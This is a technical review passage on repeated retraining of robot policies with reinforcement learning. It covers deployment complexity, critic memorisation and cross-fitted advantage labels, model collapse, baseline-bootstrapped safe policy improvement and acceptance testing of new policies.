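In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ask how many rounds of data collection a learner needs if each round can collect a large batch. They define *deployment complexity* as the number of rounds, K, an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. Each round may collect N rollouts, where N can be large but must not grow exponentially with the length of the task.

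They study tasks of H steps in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on d known features. If each round deploys a single policy with no randomness, the worst case takes on the order of dH rounds. If a round can mix many policies, the minimum is on the order of

$$\frac{H}{\lceil \log_d(NH) \rceil}$$

Huang and colleagues also give algorithms that match these limits, up to a logarithmic factor in the second case. The algorithms explore the task layer by layer, using what they learned about early steps to reach later ones.

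One round is not enough because some situations arise only after good earlier decisions. For example, a patient may abandon treatment if the first stage fails, leaving no data on the second. Each round therefore extends what the learner knows by only a few steps.

With 48 steps and 20,000 rollouts per round, as on Alibaba's platform, and an assumed ten features, the formula gives 8 rounds with mixed policies and 480 with single ones, ignoring constants. Ten times as many rollouts would only reduce the 8 rounds to about 7. This favours varying the policies over enlarging the batches, and a practical way to vary them is to give each campaign its own parameter noise. These figures describe the worst case for a learner that starts with no knowledge. A robot that already succeeds half the time reaches the late stages from the first round, so it may need fewer rounds.

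### Paying for exploration twice

Exploration lowers a robot's success rate during data collection and can also lower that of the next policy. Suppose a robot succeeds in 70% of its normal rollouts but only 40% of those in which it explores. If it explores in a tenth of its rollouts, its overall success rate during collection falls to 67%. If the next policy simply imitates this data, it will also succeed about 67% of the time, even though exploration has ended. Pessimistic training reduces this second loss only to the extent that its value estimates can move the policy away from the recorded behaviour.

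Weighting good rollouts more heavily, as Li and colleagues do, is one way to keep exploration from making the trained policy worse. Another is to use separate policies for data collection and normal work. *Offline Retraining for Online RL* (2023) lets an optimistic policy gather data, then trains a different policy offline on the true rewards, without the bonus for novelty. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Decoupling Exploration and Utilization* (2023) pairs an optimistic explorer with a pessimistic policy for use, and reports better results in 14 of 18 settings on a simulated control benchmark.

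Separate policies do not remove the first drawback, since exploratory attempts still put someone's cups or advertising budget at risk. They also bring back the passive-learner problem, so some of the data in each batch has to come from the working policy.

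## How should retraining be arranged so that errors do not build up?

Good rollouts can still produce a worse policy if the critic labels them wrongly. In systems like RECAP, the critic labels recorded actions "good" or "bad", and the policy learns to produce the ones labelled good. *PAVE* (Zhao, Yu et al., 2026) measured the effect of these labels on a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. A policy that cloned demonstrations and rollouts without labels succeeded in 81.6% of tests, while one trained on the same data with labels succeeded in 87.0%. Flipping a random 10% of the critic's labels lowered the success rate to 83.8%, removing more than half of the gain.

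### A critic that labels its own training data

Standard RECAP trains a critic on the stored rollouts and then uses it to label the same rollouts. The label depends on how the expected return changes over the next N steps:

$$A_t = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} r_{t+j} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose a robot approaches a cup in a way that leads to success 70% of the time, but in this attempt the cup slips. A sound critic's estimate drops from 0.7 to 0 at the slip, so the slip gets a low advantage. A critic that has memorised the recording outputs 0 from the first frame, so its estimate never drops and the advantage is 0 at every step. For a successful attempt it has memorised, it outputs 1 throughout, and the advantage is again 0.

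Zhao and colleagues show that this cancellation is general, because the return from any moment equals the rewards over the next N steps plus the return after that. Only small fitting errors remain. Engineers often set the threshold so that a fixed share of actions counts as good, so those errors determine which actions qualify.

In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a robot arm to move a chess king between two named squares. Their first critic, with about 3 billion parameters, had memorised its training episodes after two passes through the data and did no better than chance on others. They replaced it with a critic of 500 million parameters, trained for one pass. Four seconds into an unseen episode, before the grasp, the smaller critic separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.85. It still overfitted somewhat, with an error of 205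 time steps on unseen episodes and 135 on training episodes.

There are other ways to restrain a critic. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026) freezes the critic's random initial weights and trains only small additions to them, which lowered the critic's loss and improved the policies. *WCM* (2026) reports that during online learning, success in unfamiliar conditions first rose and then fell. A more drastic step, replacing the critic's output with zero, gave better results in those conditions at a similar level of success in familiar ones.

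### Labels from a critic trained on other rollouts

*Cross-fitting*, a technique from econometrics, repairs the labels directly. In the simplest version, an engineer splits the rollouts in half, trains one critic on each half, and uses each critic to label the other half. One policy then trains on all the labelled rollouts. All frames from a rollout must go in the same half, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a critic could otherwise label a frame using the outcome it memorised from the next one. The two values in an advantage must also come from the same critic, or a disagreement between critics would look like progress.

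*SimPT* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combined five-fold cross-fitting with a low-pass filter. Each of five critics trained on four fifths of the rollouts and labelled the remaining fifth. The filter then smoothed out fluctuations faster than about one per second, before the researchers calculated advantages over 50 steps.

They developed the method on seven simulated tasks. A policy fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task attempted each one, and a scripted expert completed the failed attempts from saved moments. In 1,400 new tests of each version, standard RECAP succeeded 76.5% of the time and the refined version 79.4%, a gain of 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.4).

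The researchers then trained both versions to plug an Ethernet cable into a computer with a real two-armed robot. The training data were 200 demonstrations, 802 episodes with human help and 670 autonomous rollouts. Across 25 arrangements of the cable and computer, standard RECAP succeeded in 18 and the refined version in 24, including the same 18. If the two policies were equally good, the six arrangements where only one succeeded would all favour the same policy only about 3% of the time. An improvement is therefore likely, but 25 trials leave its size very uncertain.

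It is also unclear which change helped, because Wang and colleagues did not test cross-fitting and the filter separately. They show value estimates from one simulated attempt to put a can in a basket. The standard critic's estimate rose before the gripper closed on the can. With cross-fitting, the estimate rose mainly as the gripper closed, which is more plausible, and the filter then removed smaller fluctuations. But the filter could account for much of the gain, since any noise in the two estimates adds noise to the advantage.

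In that study, choosing better moments to start the expert's corrections helped more than improving the labels. It raised standard RECAP from 66.6% to 76.5%. HG-DAgger, which needs no critic, reached 82.1% on the same data.

Kripner and Straka tested two-fold cross-fitting in simulation. They combined 1,000 demonstrations with 1,000 rollouts from a policy that succeeded 32% of the time, and trained each new policy from the same base model. Each result in the table comes from 1,000 tests of one policy and has a margin of error of about three points.

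| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| Cloning demonstrations only | 29.9% |
| Filtered cloning, with successful rollouts added | 32.9% |
| RECAP, ordinary labels | 30.0% |
| RECAP, cross-fitted labels | 31.3% |
| RECAP, labels from the outcome alone | 29.8% |

None of the methods clearly beat cloning. The outcome-labelled policy had learned to use the labels, since it succeeded 30% of the time when asked for good actions and 24% when asked for bad ones. After about twice as much training, filtered cloning reached 34%, cloning 32%, and the labelled versions between 29% and 32%.

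Filtered cloning's small lead is roughly the gain its extra data should produce. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to about 3,200 raised success by eight points. On that trend, adding about 320 successful rollouts would raise success by roughly two points, which is too little for this experiment to detect reliably.

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of critics and how long each one trained. The table shows success on two simulated benchmarks, averaged over five training runs.

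| Labelling | Updates per critic | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic labels its own data | 8,000 | 84.8% | 43.4% |
| Two-fold cross-fitting | 8,000 | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| Two-fold cross-fitting | 4,000 | 84.1% | 42.7% |
| Five-fold cross-fitting | 8,000 | 84.7% | 43.3% |

Two critics helped only when they received twice as much training in total. With five-fold critics, the policy was no better than without cross-fitting, which is odd because those critics were slightly more accurate on unseen episodes than the two-fold ones. Other small changes to the system had similar effects. Marking 20% or 40% of actions as good, instead of 30%, lowered scores by more than two points on both benchmarks. The default settings may suit the two-fold critics best.

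### Why might the results differ?

The simulated results of *SimPT* and the chess study conflict less than they seem to. Cross-fitting and filtering together added 2.9 points in *SimPT*, and cross-fitting alone added 1.3 points in the chess study, give or take about four points. Only the cable result is much larger.

Kripner and Straka had also removed much of the memorisation before they tried cross-fitting, by shrinking the critic and shortening its training, so there was less memorisation left to correct. The kind of task may matter too, because a grasp that is a few millimetres off can topple the king, and a critic that measures progress over a second may not detect such an error in time.

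Human help is another difference, since almost half of the cable episodes included it. Corrections give the policy good actions it would not have found alone. But when Kripner and Straka added an automatic coach, RECAP did better than cloning on their harder tests (35% to 30%) and worse on their easier ones (46% to 50%), so corrections alone don't explain the gap. No experiment has varied the critic, the filter and the corrections one at a time on the same task.

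Larchenko avoids training several critics by saving the predictions that his clothes-folding system makes during each attempt, when the network cannot yet have memorised the outcome. He never recalculates these predictions, because they become extreme and useless on rollouts that the network has since trained on. A saved prediction describes the policy at the time of the attempt, so as the data age, he gradually switches to advantages that compare the outcome with the usual success rate for the garment.

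He also subtracts only part of the predicted value from the return G that the robot went on to earn:

$$\hat{A} = G - \alpha \hat{V}, \qquad \alpha^{*} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G,\hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat V)}$$

The best fraction, α*, is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for a useless one. Larchenko used 0.5, and later estimates from his rollouts mostly fell between 0.4 and 0.8. The estimate has to use predictions on attempts the critic has not seen, because memorisation would push the estimate towards 1.

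### Keep old data or replace them?

Researchers who study text and image generators call it *model collapse* when a model gets worse after being retrained on its own output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models collapsed when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but did not collapse when the outputs accumulated alongside the original data.

The earlier example of two equally good grasps shows why. When each batch of 200 rollouts replaced the last, their shares drifted about 15 percentage points from 50% in 20 rounds. If the batches accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the pool, so its random error moves the shares a tenth as far. The variance after K rounds is then about

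$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{k^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

where p is a grasp's share and n the batch size. The typical deviation is 4.5 points after 20 rounds and hardly grows after that. If old data have to go, larger batches help. By a bound in *From Collapse to Improvement*, doubling the batch every round keeps the expected error below twice that of the first model.

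Later work asked how much outside data must keep arriving. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses a model that fits its accumulated pool exactly. If P* is the distribution of the outside data and P_t the model in round t, then

$$P_{t+1} - P^{*} = \left(1 - \frac{n_t^{\text{real}}}{N_{t+1}}\right)\left(P_t - P^{*}\right)$$

where n_t^real is the amount of outside data added and N_{t+1} is the size of the enlarged pool. Suppose the pool starts with 1,000 examples, and every round adds 900 of the model's own and 100 from outside. The gap to the outside data shrinks by 5% in the first round, but by less each time as the pool grows. About three quarters of it remains after 20 rounds, although it would eventually close. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) likewise concludes, for repeatedly fitted bell curves, that a model can avoid collapse while the share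 of outside data falls towards zero.

A robot's outcomes are always real, so the closest equivalent to outside data is behaviour the policy did not choose, such as demonstrations and human corrections. The comparison is loose, because these models copy their data while a retraining loop selects from it. Selection adds new information, but only if the checker is reliable. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that the results of retraining on checked data depend on the quality of the checker.

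Accumulating data makes a retraining loop more stable but slower to change, and it leaves the critic with many outcomes from outdated policies. As a compromise, Larchenko reduces each rollout dataset's share of the training data by 2% per training cycle, so it halves after about 34 cycles. He samples demonstrations at a fixed rate, and he kept some old successes for the garments that the robot folded worst.

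### Restarting and rebalancing

A retraining loop can also keep old data while discarding the network trained on them. RECAP retrains from the same checkpoint every round, and *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) does the same with a language model, fine-tuning the original model on all the checked data so far.

Zhao and colleagues compared restarting with continuing from the previous policy, using the same data and labels. Restarting gave 87.0% and 45.2% on the two benchmarks, compared with 84.4% and 43.1% for continuing, but took about 22% more computing time to train the policy. Larchenko restarted less systematically. Four times during the competition, he went back to an older checkpoint and trained it on everything collected since, including rollouts from the newer versions. He reports that this reliably got the policy improving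 again after it had stalled, but he ran no controls.

A restart discards bad weights but keeps bad data, as the humanoid robot that got worse in its second round showed, so the mix of data also matters. Zhao and colleagues sampled demonstrations three times as often as rollouts so that the robot's own behaviour would not dominate training. The success rate on their first benchmark rose in each of three rounds, from 81.2% to 83.6%, 85.9% and 87.0%. They report no test of other ratios, so the rise shows only that this one was workable.

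Removing actions labelled "bad" from the policy's training data lowered success from 87.0% to 83.4%, and shuffling the labels lowered it to 81.7%. The policy evidently benefited from bad examples as long as they were labelled correctly.

Larchenko balanced his demonstrations and corrections by difficulty, sampling a garment with success rate p in proportion to e^{3(1−p)}. A garment that the robot folds successfully half the time then appears 3.3 times as often as one it folds successfully 90% of the time. A success predictor trained on this sample could learn the success rate of the selected data instead of the robot's real one, so he gave over-sampled moments less weight when training the predictor.

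### Limiting each update to what the data support

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a simple rule for deciding when a new policy may depart from the current one, the *baseline*. Wherever the data contain fewer than N∧ trials of an action in some state, the new policy copies the baseline:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{baseline}}(a \mid s) \quad \text{if } N(s,a) < N_{\wedge}$$

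The remaining probability goes to the best of the well-tested actions. Suppose a robot uses grasp A 60% of the time, C 30% and B 10%. A and C have plenty of data, and A looks better than C. B has only 20 trials, below the threshold of 50. The new policy therefore keeps B at 10% and uses A the other 90% of the time.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than

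$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2L}{N_{\wedge}}} \;-\; \text{estimated improvement}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2mk}{\delta} + m\ln 2$$

where V_max is the largest possible return, m the number of states and k the number of actions. The guarantee is very weak at practical thresholds. In their grid world, which has 25 states, four actions and γ = 0.95, reducing the first term to 0.1 with δ = 0.05 would take a threshold of about 33 million trials. They used thresholds such as 10 and 20.

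The rule nevertheless worked well at those thresholds. In 100,000 runs of the grid-world experiment with randomly generated datasets, ordinary offline learning improved on the baseline on average. But its worst 1% of policies were sometimes very poor even with large datasets, because a few actions appeared only once or twice in the data and happened to turn out well. Policies that followed the rule almost never did worse than the baseline. In a simulated helicopter task, a standard deep-learning algorithm produced a policy much worse than the baseline, while the version restricted by the rule produced a better one.

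The rule can be too cautious when the baseline is poor and the dataset small. It also requires counts, which is a problem for a robot with cameras because it never sees exactly the same state twice. The helicopter version counted similar states instead, using a distance measure that would not suit raw images. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced the sharp threshold with a limit on change that tightens as uncertainty grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) found that estimating an unknown baseline from the data reduces performance only slightly, which is useful when people produced some of the recordings.

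### When caution keeps an action untested

Caution clearly helps within one round. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved this for lower confidence bounds, and *ALOE* (2026) found on a real robot that combining several critics pessimistically worked better than averaging them with new objects. But *Rainbow-DemoRL* (2026) notes that conservative Q-learning tends to underestimate values severely, and describes a variant that stops its estimates from falling below the returns of the recorded behaviour. This corrects excessive pessimism about what the old policy did, but provides no evidence about actions that policy avoided.

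The best choice for one round can be wrong over several, as two versions of the baseline rule show. In the earlier example, B works 70% of the time and A 60%, but B began with only 10 successes in 20 trials. The strict version keeps B at 10% of attempts, or 20 of the next 200. After two rounds, B has 60 trials, enough to pass the threshold, and there is about a 70% chance that its record is better than A's.

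The relaxed version can reduce the share of a rarely tried action but not increase it. Since B looks worse than A, the new policy drops B immediately, and no later batch corrects the mistake. Laroche and colleagues found that the relaxed version usually did better after a single batch, even though it lacks the formal guarantee. They warned that repeated batches might be an exception, because it may then be worthwhile to keep exploring rarely tried actions.

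The strict version also has a drawback, because it keeps using rarely tried actions that really are bad. Najib and colleagues seek a compromise for industrial control. Their method trains several models of the system and searches for policies that stay within the range of the data, but it also rewards diversity so that each deployment collects more informative data. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues combine limits on policy change with advice from a teacher, which can include actions the agent would never choose based on its own data.

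### Testing a policy before accepting it

None of these precautions guarantees that a new policy is better, so engineers can test it before it replaces the old one. RL-100 accepts an update if an offline estimate of performance is good enough. The chess study gives reasons to test policies with real attempts instead. With 100 demonstrations, the error on held-out recordings was lowest when the policy's success rate was zero, and it more than doubled as the success rate rose to 10%. The average error in predicted movements was also a poor guide, staying between 22 and 24 millimetres for five policies although their success rates ranged from 8% to 48%.

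The policy must also have finished training before it is tested. Kripner and Straka tested one version that succeeded 29% of the time. After they continued its training while reducing the size of the updates to zero, it succeeded 60% of the time. Testing only the unfinished version could have led an engineer to reject a good policy.

Test positions no longer measure a policy fairly once engineers have used them to choose settings. In *SimPT*, the refined policy succeeded in 85.0% of the validation tests used for tuning, but in 79.4% of fresh tests. Standard RECAP's success rate dropped by a similar amount, from 81.4% to 76.5%.

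Small tests can also miss gradual declines. If a policy's true success rate has fallen from 80% to 75%, it will still score higher than its predecessor about a quarter of the time when each is tested on 50 trials. Several such declines can add up when each policy has to beat only the one before it. Comparing every candidate with the best earlier policy, on the same fresh positions, makes this less likely. The rollouts from a rejected policy are still worth keeping, because training the critic on them can correct estimates that were too high.

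An acceptance test cannot reveal an opportunity that both the old and new policies miss, such as grasp B when both use only grasp A.
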